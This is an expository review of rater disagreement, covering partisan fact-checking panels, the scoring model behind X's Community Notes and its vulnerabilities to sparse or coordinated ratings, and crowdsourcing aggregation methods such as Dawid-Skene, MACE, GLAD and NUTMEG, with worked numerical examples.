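The reasons for disagreement attributed to raters also depend on the item. When "said the report" was added to a sentence about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 raters still judged that the sentence followed from the original text, which didn't contain those words. Only seven did so when "all year round" was added to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment, and 32 did when "American" was added to "current history". Jiang and de Marneffe worked from each item's vote counts, which can't show whether particular raters habitually overlook additions.

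Uncertainty about what a text means and uncertainty about how to use the labels call for different treatment. In one item, Sir James nods after someone says "It's absurd", and 63 raters accepted that he thinks it absurd while 35 chose "neutral". They might all consider it equally likely that he agrees and differ only in how likely a conclusion must be before they say it follows. An offset for each rater would capture this difference. Conclusions that are likely but not certain were the most common reason for disagreement, accounting for 165 of the 508 assignments, so offsets could be useful for many inference items.

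Offsets would help less with a text about the Mughal emperor Jahangir's wife, whose father served as prime minister. The raters split 24 to 45 to 31 among "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" on the claim that Jahangir had served as prime minister. The claim contradicts the text if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, but it is neutral if the two men could have served at different times. A rater who is strict about evidence could still assume either.

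Jiang and de Marneffe suggest collecting slider ratings, multiple labels or explanations to distinguish the two cases. If raters differ only in how much certainty they require in the Sir James example, they should all rate his agreement as roughly equally likely on a slider. Explanations would be more useful for the prime minister example because they could show which assumption each rater made.

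## Do people who judge whether claims are true or misleading form camps?

Partisan raters are harder on claims that hurt their own side and easier on claims that hurt the other side. Correcting for each rater's overall strictness can't remove this pattern. Raters are therefore most likely to differ in more than how they use the labels when they judge political news. Some researchers have asked people about their politics and compared the groups' ratings. Others have inferred who agrees with whom from hundreds of millions of ratings on the social network X.

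### Lay raters and fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, while three professional fact-checkers researched all 207. The researchers then formed politically balanced panels of Democrats and Republicans and compared the panels' average ratings with the fact-checkers' ratings.

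When raters could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers, and the average of 22 correlated at 0.66. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, so Allen and colleagues conclude that a small panel of laypeople can match professionals. However, this comparison favors the panels, because they were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which contains less noise than the individual ratings the fact-checkers were compared with. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with each of the others' would correlate at about 0.72 with their average, slightly higher than the panel of 22 did.

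The fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard, since all three put an article in the same category only 49% of the time. They agreed less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69).

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by scoring every panel, lay or professional, against a single journalist who was not on it. The study assembled 374 articles, including those from Allen and colleagues' study, and analysed the 368 still online. For each article and condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading the article was on a seven-point scale. Some raters only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links the searchers had found, including the most popular ones among liberals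 and among conservatives.

| | No research | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles flagged by Facebook | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The same, other articles flagged by Facebook | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | over 54 | 15.2 | over 54 |

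Liberals and conservatives agreed more when they had looked at evidence. More people dropped out or failed the entry test when they had to search, so the searchers may already have been more conscientious. But about as many people qualified for reviewing links (39% of those assigned) as for rating without research (41%), and the reviewers had the smallest partisan gap, so selection can't explain the whole effect. Looking at evidence made little difference for a separate collection of popular news articles, where the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.85 whatever the raters did.

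Closer agreement between the camps also didn't always mean better judgements. Raters who reviewed links agreed more across party lines than those who did their own searches, but large panels of them predicted journalists' ratings less well. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same few links led raters to make the same mistakes.

The partisan difference was real but modest. Among the searchers, the ratings of two random groups of 18 would correlate at 0.94, compared with 0.88 for 18 liberals and 18 conservatives. Liberals were also closer to the journalists. Seven liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as three other journalists did, while 18 conservatives predicted them less well than two journalists did. Resnick and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which camp was nearer the truth. Liberals may have judged better, or the journalists may have shared their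 bias.

### Why a balanced panel can work despite the camps

Resnick and colleagues explain such results by treating each judgement as the sum of the truth about the article, an offset shared by the rater's group, and the rater's own noise. Averaging many raters removes the noise. To see what happens to the offsets, suppose that liberals rate article *j* at $T_j + g_j$ on average and conservatives rate it at $T_j - g_j$. If a share $\pi$ of the panel is liberal, the panel's average is

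$$T_j + (2\pi - 1)\,g_j$$

In a balanced panel, $\pi$ is one half and the offset disappears. If 80% of the panel is liberal, 60% of the liberal offset remains.

How much balancing matters depends on how far apart the camps are. If the two camps' averages vary equally across articles and correlate at $\rho$, each camp's average correlates with the balanced average at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For political articles rated without research, $\rho$ was 0.69, which gives 0.92. Either camp alone would therefore rank the articles much as a balanced panel would. This helps explain why, in Allen and colleagues' study, panels of 26 Democrats were not significantly better than balanced panels of 26, even though Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did.

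So camps can be real, and detectable with enough ratings, even when most of the variation in their ratings is shared. The two trios in table A are the opposite extreme. They contradict each other on every claim, so $\rho$ is −1, the formula gives zero, and a balanced average is the same for every claim.

Balancing two parties also protects only those parties. Allen and colleagues note that Democrats and Republicans are about equally numerous in the United States, and warn that averaging could let a majority get false claims about a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority, rated as true.

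Balancing a panel by party also does not remove errors that both camps make. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, had 302 American crowd workers judge statements by American and Australian politicians. On a three-level scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), workers rated statements 0.33 higher on average than experts had. A panel with equal numbers from each party would have the same error. If the error were the same for every statement, the ranking of statements would not change, but a platform that used a fixed cut-off would pass too many false claims.

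Workers also overrated statements more if they liked the speaker. The correlation was 0.25, so liking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their errors. Draws and colleagues also expected workers to favour statements from their own party, but their preregistered test found no significant evidence of this (p = 0.11). A third of the statements came from Australian politicians, whom American workers had little reason to favour or oppose, which weakens the result as evidence against partisan camps.

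Low agreement between raters is not evidence of camps either. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) collected ten ratings each for political statements of the same kind, and the raters' agreement (alpha) was between 0.07 and 0.13. But after the researchers averaged the ratings and merged the experts' six labels into two, statements on the true side scored clearly higher than those on the false side. Ordinary noise could produce both results, because if two raters' scores correlate at only 0.1, the averages of two separate panels of ten still correlate at 0.53.

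### How Community Notes scores a note

All of these studies started from what people said about their own politics, whereas X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings. When a post seems misleading, a contributor can write a short note that corrects it or adds context, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They are rating the note rather than the post, and accuracy is only one consideration. A rater may find an accurate note unhelpful because it misses the point of the post, or may reject any note on a post that they think needs no correction.

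X publishes a note beneath the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, a principle known as bridging. The rule in Meta's *Community Notes* is similar: people who have disagreed about earlier notes have to agree that this one is helpful. X's basic model predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The overall mean $\mu$ is the same for everyone, $i_u$ is high for lenient raters, and $i_n$ is how helpful raters find the note beyond what the other terms predict. The rater and the note each have a position, $f_u$ and $f_n$, on a single axis of viewpoints. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. In the terms used for textual inference, $i_u$ is an offset and $f_u$ is a slope, the weight the rater gives to a hidden feature of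 the notes. The model infers this feature from the ratings, without using any text.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks. The fitting procedure pulls all the terms towards zero, but it penalises $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoint positions. When a viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model therefore tends to attribute that support to the viewpoint rather than to the note.

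Suppose 40 raters of average leniency judge a note, 32 of them at position +0.5 and eight at −0.5, and $\mu$ is 0.2. All 32 find the note helpful and all eight find it unhelpful. Without penalties, the note's two terms would have to satisfy

$$0.2 + i_n + 0.5f_n = 1, \qquad 0.2 + i_n - 0.5f_n = 0$$

which gives $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 1$. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on $i_n$ has the effect of about nine extra ratings that give the note no support, and the penalty on $f_n$ is a fifth as large. With the raters' positions held fixed, the model then looks for the $i_n$ and $f_n$ that minimise

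$$\sum_u (r_{un} - 0.2 - i_n - f_u f_n)^2 + 9\,i_n^2 + 1.8\,f_n^2$$

This gives 0.28 and 0.87, so the note fails both tests even though 80% of its raters found it helpful. The next table compares this result with two other ways 80% of raters could have supported the note.

| Helpful ratings at +0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Note term $i_n$ | Note position $f_n$ | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
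| 32 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.87 | No |
| 26 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 13 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | No |

The same share of helpful ratings is enough when the support comes from both sides. With half as many ratings in the same proportions, that share is no longer enough, because the penalty has a larger effect when there are fewer ratings.

A note can therefore go unpublished without having divided its raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of X's main scoring model but scored too low on $i_n$. About a third of them would eventually pass if further ratings resembled those they already had.

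### One axis of disagreement or several?

X's model represents only one kind of disagreement, as a single axis on which each rater and each note has a position. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one axis is enough by refitting the model with more axes to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. For each axis, the model multiplies the rater's position by the note's, then adds up the products. The researchers hid 2% of the ratings and measured how far the model's predictions were from them on a scale from 0 to 1.

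X later replaced the public data with a much smaller release, so the only comparison that includes a third axis uses 55.7 million ratings.

| Viewpoint axes | Error, 55.7 million ratings | Error, 212.9 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| Three | 0.2892 | Not completed |

In the smaller dataset, the first axis reduces the squared error by a third, the second removes 12% of what is left, and the third less than 1%. These gains are large compared with those in the textual inference study by Gantt and colleagues, where adding individual slopes to offsets brought no reliable improvement. The difference may be due partly to the material and partly to the amount of data per rater. In the larger dataset, raters gave about 200 ratings each on average, and the model has to estimate only one or two slopes for each of them.

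The hidden ratings were essential to the test because the variance in the notes' positions splits between two axes in much the same way on real and shuffled data. The split was 57% to 43% on the real data, and 50% to 50% after Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the rating values among all the pairs of raters and notes. But on the shuffled data, the two axes did not improve predictions of the hidden ratings.

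A second axis could also reflect the topics of notes rather than the outlooks of raters. To test this, the researchers estimated raters' positions from their ratings on eight topics, which excluded COVID-19 and vaccines as well as Ukraine and Russia. They kept these positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each omitted topic to estimate its notes' positions, and predicted the other half. Adding the second axis reduced the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID-19 and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the raters' positions on the second axis. How people rated notes on immigration, guns or cryptocurrency therefore helped predict which notes about vaccines they would find helpful.

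The first axis appears to be political left and right. Notes on immigration, elections and climate lie far from its centre on either side, while notes on scams and cryptocurrency mostly lie closer to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This is plausible, but nobody asked the raters whom they trust. The second axis is also weakly related to leniency and to the region or language group that X assigns raters to. The second dimension that carried over to new topics correlated equally weakly with both main axes (0.26 in absolute value), so the transfer test supports a second dimension but doesn't show that it is trust.

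X is much less likely to publish notes that divide raters on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% of the fifth that were most divisive. The most divisive notes also receive a low $i_n$ when the model has two axes, so their low scores don't come from using a single axis. But a single-axis model doesn't show why a note scored low. In that model, a note that everyone finds mediocre can look much the same as one that raters at one end of the second axis like and raters at the other end dislike.

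### Two camps or a gradient?

The model lets raters take any position on an axis, so it doesn't assume camps. Whether they appear to form two camps depends on which raters are included. Values of Sarle's bimodality coefficient above 0.555 suggest two peaks, and all raters together score only 0.378 on the left–right axis. But the model pulls people with few ratings towards the centre, which can fill a gap between two camps. The coefficient is 0.597 among the 600,000 people with at least 50 ratings and 0.641 among those with at least 100. A plot of the more active raters' positions also shows two concentrations.

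This is fairly good evidence that active raters form two political camps, but many of them may be in between, because an even spread would score only slightly lower. The busiest 10% of raters supply 61.5% of all ratings, so active raters have an outsized influence on the result. Contributors also choose which notes to rate, whereas Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random. People who seek out notes on the most divisive subjects may look more divided than they would on a random selection.

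On the second axis, the coefficient stays between 0.20 and 0.38 at every level of activity, so Andreou and Sirivianos call the axis a gradient. Two overlapping groups would also fit these values, because the coefficient passes the threshold only when groups are far apart.

The camps may also depend on the rules under which people rate. Until the end of February 2022, Twitter (now X) published notes according to the share of raters who found them helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, fitted the same viewpoint model to ratings from before and after the switch to bridging. Before the switch, the distributions of rater and note positions each had two peaks, which became less pronounced over the following months. Contributors also divided less cleanly into two opposing blocs, although the share of negative interactions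 between them rose from 32% to 39%.

The positions of people who were active in both periods shifted similarly, so newcomers alone can't explain the change. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to a system that rewards agreement across camps. But the new rule took effect four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which must have changed what people wrote notes about. If Ukraine divides raters along different lines from domestic politics, as the two-axis model suggests, a single-axis model could show weaker camps even if nobody had changed how they rate.

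It isn't certain that the camps last. Andreou and Sirivianos hid a random selection of ratings rather than the most recent ones, so their test shows that raters are consistent across notes and topics, but not how stable their positions are from year to year.

### Do verdicts on notes last?

A note's status can change for two weeks, after which X locks it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or if it came from an account with many followers.

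Displaying a note changed how people rated it. Ratings per quarter-hour immediately rose by 39%. Raters whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, and raters who usually disagreed with the author became more negative. Both shifts in opinion were larger for notes that later disappeared. So the verdict of early raters may not hold once more partisan raters arrive.

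Chuai and colleagues argue that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating, and less because they are poor. In one test, they reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposed raters gave after display, and notes that had disappeared scored higher. But leaving out the most negative group of raters would raise a note's score whether those raters were biased or had spotted a real fault, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

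The study also reports that the similarity between pairs of raters has two peaks, which would suggest distinct groups. This is weaker evidence of camps than the tests on hidden ratings. The researchers gave every rater and every note 200 viewpoint positions, so the model had about 156 million parameters to fit 34.6 million ratings, and they removed the penalties that normally prevent overfitting. A model this flexible can place two raters close together or far apart just to reproduce their ratings of the few notes they both rated.

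Published notes seem to satisfy people who didn't choose to rate them. X sometimes shows notes to randomly selected users, and Laprevotte reports that 90.8% of these users' ratings of published notes were "helpful", excluding ratings of "somewhat helpful". The figure covers notes published between November 2025 and August 2026, after X had changed its scoring system several times, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that many notes disappeared.

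Camps also make it harder to tell honest disagreement from sabotage. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40%, even though all the simulated raters were honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. The algorithm normally removes raters who keep departing from the consensus, but by then these raters had shifted the consensus.

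Notes can also be approved when they shouldn't be. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the approval threshold in X's core model. The paper reports that X has since introduced countermeasures.

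## What do aggregation methods assume about raters who disagree?

X publishes a note only if raters from both camps support it, but most labelling projects combine labels with methods that don't account for camps. These one-truth models assume that every item has one correct label and treat any other label as an error. A few newer methods, called group-truth models, allow each group of raters its own correct label.

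To see what these assumptions lead to, suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. The two groups give the same answers to most true-or-false claims but opposite answers to the divisive ones. Everyone works carefully, so the disagreement doesn't come from careless mistakes.

### Equal votes

Majority voting uses no information about the raters, and a label counts the same whoever gave it. If five random raters label each claim, the minority's answer to a divisive claim wins only when at least three of the five belong to the minority. The probability of this is

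$$\sum_{m=3}^{5}\binom{5}{m}\,0.2^m\,0.8^{5-m} \approx 0.058$$

The vote therefore returns the majority group's answer on about 94% of divisive claims and the minority's on the other 5.8%. The finished labels don't show on which claims the minority's answer won. Collecting more labels per claim makes the vote more predictable but also removes more of the minority's view. With eleven labels, the minority's answer wins only 1.2% of the time.

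Majority voting works well when raters disagree only because they make mistakes and each item has enough labels. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found it hard to beat on 19 datasets, 16 of which had at least five labels per item.

### A table of errors for each rater

Some raters make more mistakes than others, and they may make different kinds of mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate these error rates for medical records, where nobody knows the patient's true condition. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $\pi^{(i)}_{kc}$ that rater *i* chooses label *c* when the correct label is *k*.

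The table has separate rows for true and false claims, so it can describe someone who says "true" too readily. Suppose a rater labels 95% of true claims "true", but also 60% of false ones. A "true" from this rater multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.6, while a "false" multiplies the odds that it is false by eight.

The algorithm is expectation-maximisation, as in latent class analysis, but here it alternates between estimating the correct labels and the error tables. If $p_k$ is the share of items whose correct label is *k*, the probability that this is the correct label for item *j* is

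$$P(T_j=k \mid y) \propto p_k\prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

Suppose three raters judge whether each of 200 claims is true or false, and the majority votes "true" on half of them. All three raters agree on 94 claims. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 22 claims, rater 2 on 42, and rater 3 on 42. Each of these four patterns is equally common among the claims voted "true" and those voted "false".

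The algorithm can start by taking the majority's labels as correct. Rater 1 then has an error rate of 11%, and raters 2 and 3 have error rates of 21%. For a claim that only rater 1 called true, the formula compares 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 for "true" with 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 for "false", which gives a 36% probability that rater 1 is right. To complete the round, the algorithm recalculates the tables, counting such a claim as 36% true and 64% false. Rater 1's estimated accuracy falls from 89% to 88%, and that of raters 2 and 3 falls from 79% to 75%.

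| Who disagreed with the other two | Claims | Probability that this rater is right, first round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 22 | 36% | 78% |
| Rater 2 | 42 | 11% | 5% |
| Rater 3 | 42 | 11% | 5% |

In the third round, the probability that rater 1 is right passes 50%, so the algorithm switches from the majority's answer to rater 1's on all 22 claims. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at 95% for rater 1 and 70% for the others.

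The algorithm has no correct answers to compare the labels against. It treats rater 1 as more reliable because raters 2 and 3 each agree with rater 1 more often than they agree with each other. This pattern of agreement is good evidence of accuracy if all three raters are trying to find the same answer and make their errors independently.

### Guessing and difficulty

Error tables need a lot of data. With five possible labels, each rater's table contains 20 probabilities to estimate. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, reduce this to five by assuming that a rater either tries or doesn't. On each item, rater *i* tries with probability $\theta_i$ and then always gives the correct label. Otherwise the rater picks a label from personal habit, choosing *c* with probability $\xi_{ic}$ whatever the item:

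$$P(y_{ij}=c) = \theta_i\,\mathbf{1}[c=T_j] + (1-\theta_i)\,\xi_{ic}$$

MACE resembles cultural consensus theory, in which a rater either knows the answer or guesses, but it also allows raters to have favourite guesses. A rater who always clicks the first option has a $\theta_i$ near zero and a $\xi_i$ concentrated on one label. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real raters sometimes try and fail, but they leave this out to focus the model on detecting labels unrelated to the correct answer.

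They tested MACE on three language tasks that had expert labels, including textual inference. The best version's estimates of $\theta_i$ correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with how often each rater matched the experts. Each rater's average kappa with the others correlated less strongly, at between 0.13 and 0.80. But a rater with a defensible reading that the experts didn't share would have counted as inaccurate in this test.

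Neither model allows some items to be harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add difficulty in a model called GLAD, for tasks with two labels. The probability that rater *i* labels item *j* correctly is

$$P(y_{ij}=T_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's ability and $1/\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty. On the hardest items, where $\beta_j$ is close to zero, even the best rater is right only half the time. A negative $\alpha_i$ describes a rater who tends to give the opposite of the correct label, whether out of malice or because they misunderstood the task. GLAD reverses such a rater's labels and counts them as evidence for the other answer.

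Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good raters labelled 95% of the hard images correctly and bad raters 54%, while everyone labelled the easy ones correctly. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but this ratio is probably reversed. A majority vote of such a panel would almost never be wrong, whereas with 25 bad raters for every good one it would mislabel about 10% or 11% of the images, close to the reported figure.

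The Dawid–Skene model does worse than GLAD because bad raters get all the easy images right. This makes them 77% accurate overall, so the model gives their votes on hard images much more weight than it should.

### How a careful minority rater looks

Divisive claims cause a similar problem, because a rater's record on all claims determines how much their vote counts on each. If 30% of claims are divisive and the model treats the majority group's answers as correct, a minority rater who never makes a mistake appears only 70% accurate.

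In MACE, the other 30% can only come from guessing. If the rater's guesses are evenly divided between "true" and "false", an accuracy of 70% requires $\theta_i + (1-\theta_i)/2 = 0.7$, so $\theta_i$ is 0.4. This careful person would therefore be modeled as guessing on 60% of claims.

For two labels, a one-truth model that has learned each rater's accuracy $p_i$ gives their vote the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

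provided that the rater is equally accurate on true and false claims, which are equally common. Suppose that everyone slips on 5% of claims. A majority rater is then 95% accurate and has a weight of 2.94. A minority rater matches the supposed truth on 95% of the shared claims and 5% of the divisive ones, or 68% overall, which gives a weight of 0.75. One majority rater therefore counts for almost as much as four minority raters.

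If three minority raters and two majority raters judge a divisive claim and nobody makes a mistake, a simple majority vote returns the minority's answer. With these weights, the model instead assigns a 97% probability to the majority group's answer. The minority's answer wins only if it gets at least four of the five labels, which happens 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a simple vote. The weights also give minority raters too little influence on the shared claims, where they are as reliable as anyone else.

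Minority raters appear less accurate as the share of divisive claims grows. If half of the claims are divisive, these raters get zero weight. If 80% are, and nobody makes mistakes, their apparent accuracy is 20% and their weight is negative, so both the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD treat their "true" as evidence for "false". MACE can't do this because $\theta_i$ can't fall below zero.

GLAD's difficulty term reduces the penalty for disagreeing somewhat. GLAD estimates divisive claims as difficult, and departing from the accepted answer on a difficult item lowers a rater's estimated ability less. But GLAD still treats a divisive claim as a hard question with one answer, even though each group finds it easy and gives a different answer.

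A careful minority rater tends to disagree with the majority on the same claims as other minority raters, while a guesser's disagreements are scattered over all claims. One-truth models of this kind can't use this pattern to tell the two apart, because they assume that raters' errors are independent once the correct label (and in GLAD, the difficulty) is known.

### Communities that share error tables

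A model can include types of rater and still assume that each item has one correct label. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) extends the Dawid–Skene approach by placing each rater in a community. Each community has a typical error table, and each member's own table is partially pooled towards it instead of towards the overall average. The model estimates the tables, the memberships and the correct labels together, and the researchers choose the number of communities that best explains the data.

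In one dataset, 1,118 workers compared two pages of search results and could prefer either page or neither. The model found four communities. About 47% of the workers nearly always took a side, 34% nearly always chose "neither", and 19% belonged to two fairly accurate communities. In a dataset on the sentiment of tweets about the weather, 91% of workers were in one well-calibrated community, 4% leaned towards neutral answers and 5% leaned towards decisive ones.

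To check the communities, Venanzi and colleagues estimated a separate error table for each rater in the search data, ran k-means on the tables, and found four similar clusters. This gives some support to the descriptions of the communities but not to their number, because they set k-means to return four clusters.

These communities describe how people use the labels, relative to a correct label that is the same for everyone. They would be a poor way to find the invented minority, whose error table shows only that its members are right 70% of the time. A rater who guesses on 60% of claims has the same table, so the model would put that rater in the same community as the minority. It would also group two minorities with matching tables, even if they disagreed with the majority about entirely different claims. Sharing error tables makes better use of sparse labels, but it doesn't preserve a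 minority's answers.

### A correct label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, turn MACE into a group-truth model by giving each item a separate correct label for each group. The model describes how labels arise in these steps:

1. For each item and each group, it draws a correct label, with every label equally likely.
2. For each label a rater gives, it draws whether the rater is trying, with probability $\theta_i$.
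3. A rater who is trying gives their own group's correct label.
4. A rater who isn't trying picks a label from personal habit.

If $g(i)$ is rater *i*'s group, the formula for MACE becomes

$$P(y_{ij}=c) = \theta_i\,\mathbf{1}[c=T_{j,g(i)}] + (1-\theta_i)\,\xi_{ic}$$

With enough labels, the careful minority rater now has a $\theta_i$ near 1, because their answers match their group's. A minority rater who guesses still has a low $\theta_i$, because their answers match neither group's.

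Ivey and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items had two possible labels and received five answers, so raters labelled about 17 items on average. The share of divisive items ranged from none to all, and the average rate of random answers ranged from 0% to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's answers. Majority voting, MACE, the Dawid–Skene model and two related methods got more of the minority's answers wrong as the share of divisive items grew.

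The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the artificial raters behaved as the model assumes. They formed two separate groups, the model was given each rater's group, and each group had exactly one answer to every item. The results show what is possible when these assumptions hold, but they don't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

Small groups were a problem for NUTMEG even under these conditions. In another simulation, 20% of items were divisive and raters answered at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the minority's correct label.

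| Labels per item | Minority of 10% | Minority of 20% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of the items, so giving the minority the majority's answers would have been correct about 80% of the time. NUTMEG was less accurate than that for a 10% minority until there were nine labels per item, and for a 20% minority when there were three labels per item.

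If a minority group makes up 20% of raters and five random raters label an item, there is a 33% chance that none of them belongs to the minority and a 41% chance that exactly one does. If none does, NUTMEG can estimate the minority's answer from other items on which the majority gave the same answer. If exactly one does, NUTMEG takes that person's label as the minority's answer, even if the label was a mistake. It doesn't use the majority's answer to correct the mistake, because it assumes in advance that the groups' answers are unrelated. Partial pooling towards the overall answer would help.

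Ivey and colleagues also used real ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, reduced from a five-point scale to two labels. They grouped raters by age, gender, race or education, ran NUTMEG on each grouping, and trained language models on the resulting labels. The models then predicted how new raters in each demographic group would split between the two labels.

For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave significantly better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or individual labels, except when the groups were based on race. For offensiveness, the differences weren't significant. When the researchers read the offensiveness items, they found disagreements that demographic groups can't explain. Some texts could be read as sincere or sarcastic, and raters differed over whether friendly swearing is offensive.

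Some of the gain for politeness may come from predicting each group's labels separately, rather than from NUTMEG's treatment of noise. The models trained on NUTMEG's labels did this, while those trained on majority votes or MACE's labels made one prediction for everyone. Taking a majority vote within each group would have shown how much separate predictions help on their own. Random groups of the same sizes, like those Orlikowski and colleagues used as a control, would have shown whether the demographic divisions mattered.

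NUTMEG also needs each rater's group as input. The groups can come from demographics or from a clustering method, but Ivey and colleagues tested it only with known groups. If the division is wrong, it makes the same error within each group that MACE makes overall. Suppose an analyst divides the invented panel into men and women, and 20% of each hold the minority view. The majority view then prevails in both groups, so NUTMEG shows men and women agreeing, and the careful minority raters again look like people who guess. This risk is realistic because groups inferred from labels have so far matched demographic groups only weakly.

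Even if raters are grouped correctly, it is a strong assumption that each group has only one answer. If raters vary along a continuum, those near the boundary between groups may disagree with their own group's answer, and NUTMEG would count those disagreements as guesses.

### Filtering out raters

Many projects not only reduce the weight of raters whose labels look unreliable but remove them entirely, which can exclude careful raters. In the invented panel, 30% of claims are divisive, so a minority rater who never slips matches the majority group's answers 70% of the time. A majority rater who guesses on half of the claims matches those answers 75% of the time. A filter based on this score would therefore remove the careful minority rater first.

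Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets that still included known spammers, people who had failed quality checks. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences and opinions. The researchers ranked everyone by MACE's estimate of competence, CrowdTruth's quality score or average kappa with the other raters, and removed people starting with the lowest ranked.

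They counted how many people each filter correctly classified as spammers or genuine raters. By this measure, a filter beats removing nobody only when most of the people it removes are spammers. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. On the opinion survey, no filter beat removing nobody at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed were always genuine raters.

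As the filters removed more people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters. The labels also generally became less varied, especially with CrowdTruth, whose weights favour raters who agree with others.

The filters failed partly because they are based on a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. Most of the real spammers had label patterns within the normal range, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. In tests with artificial spammers, all three filters were good at finding those who answered at random, but only MACE was good at finding those who always gave the dataset's most common answer, and only on the harmful-language data. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with other raters more often than a careful person with unusual opinions does.

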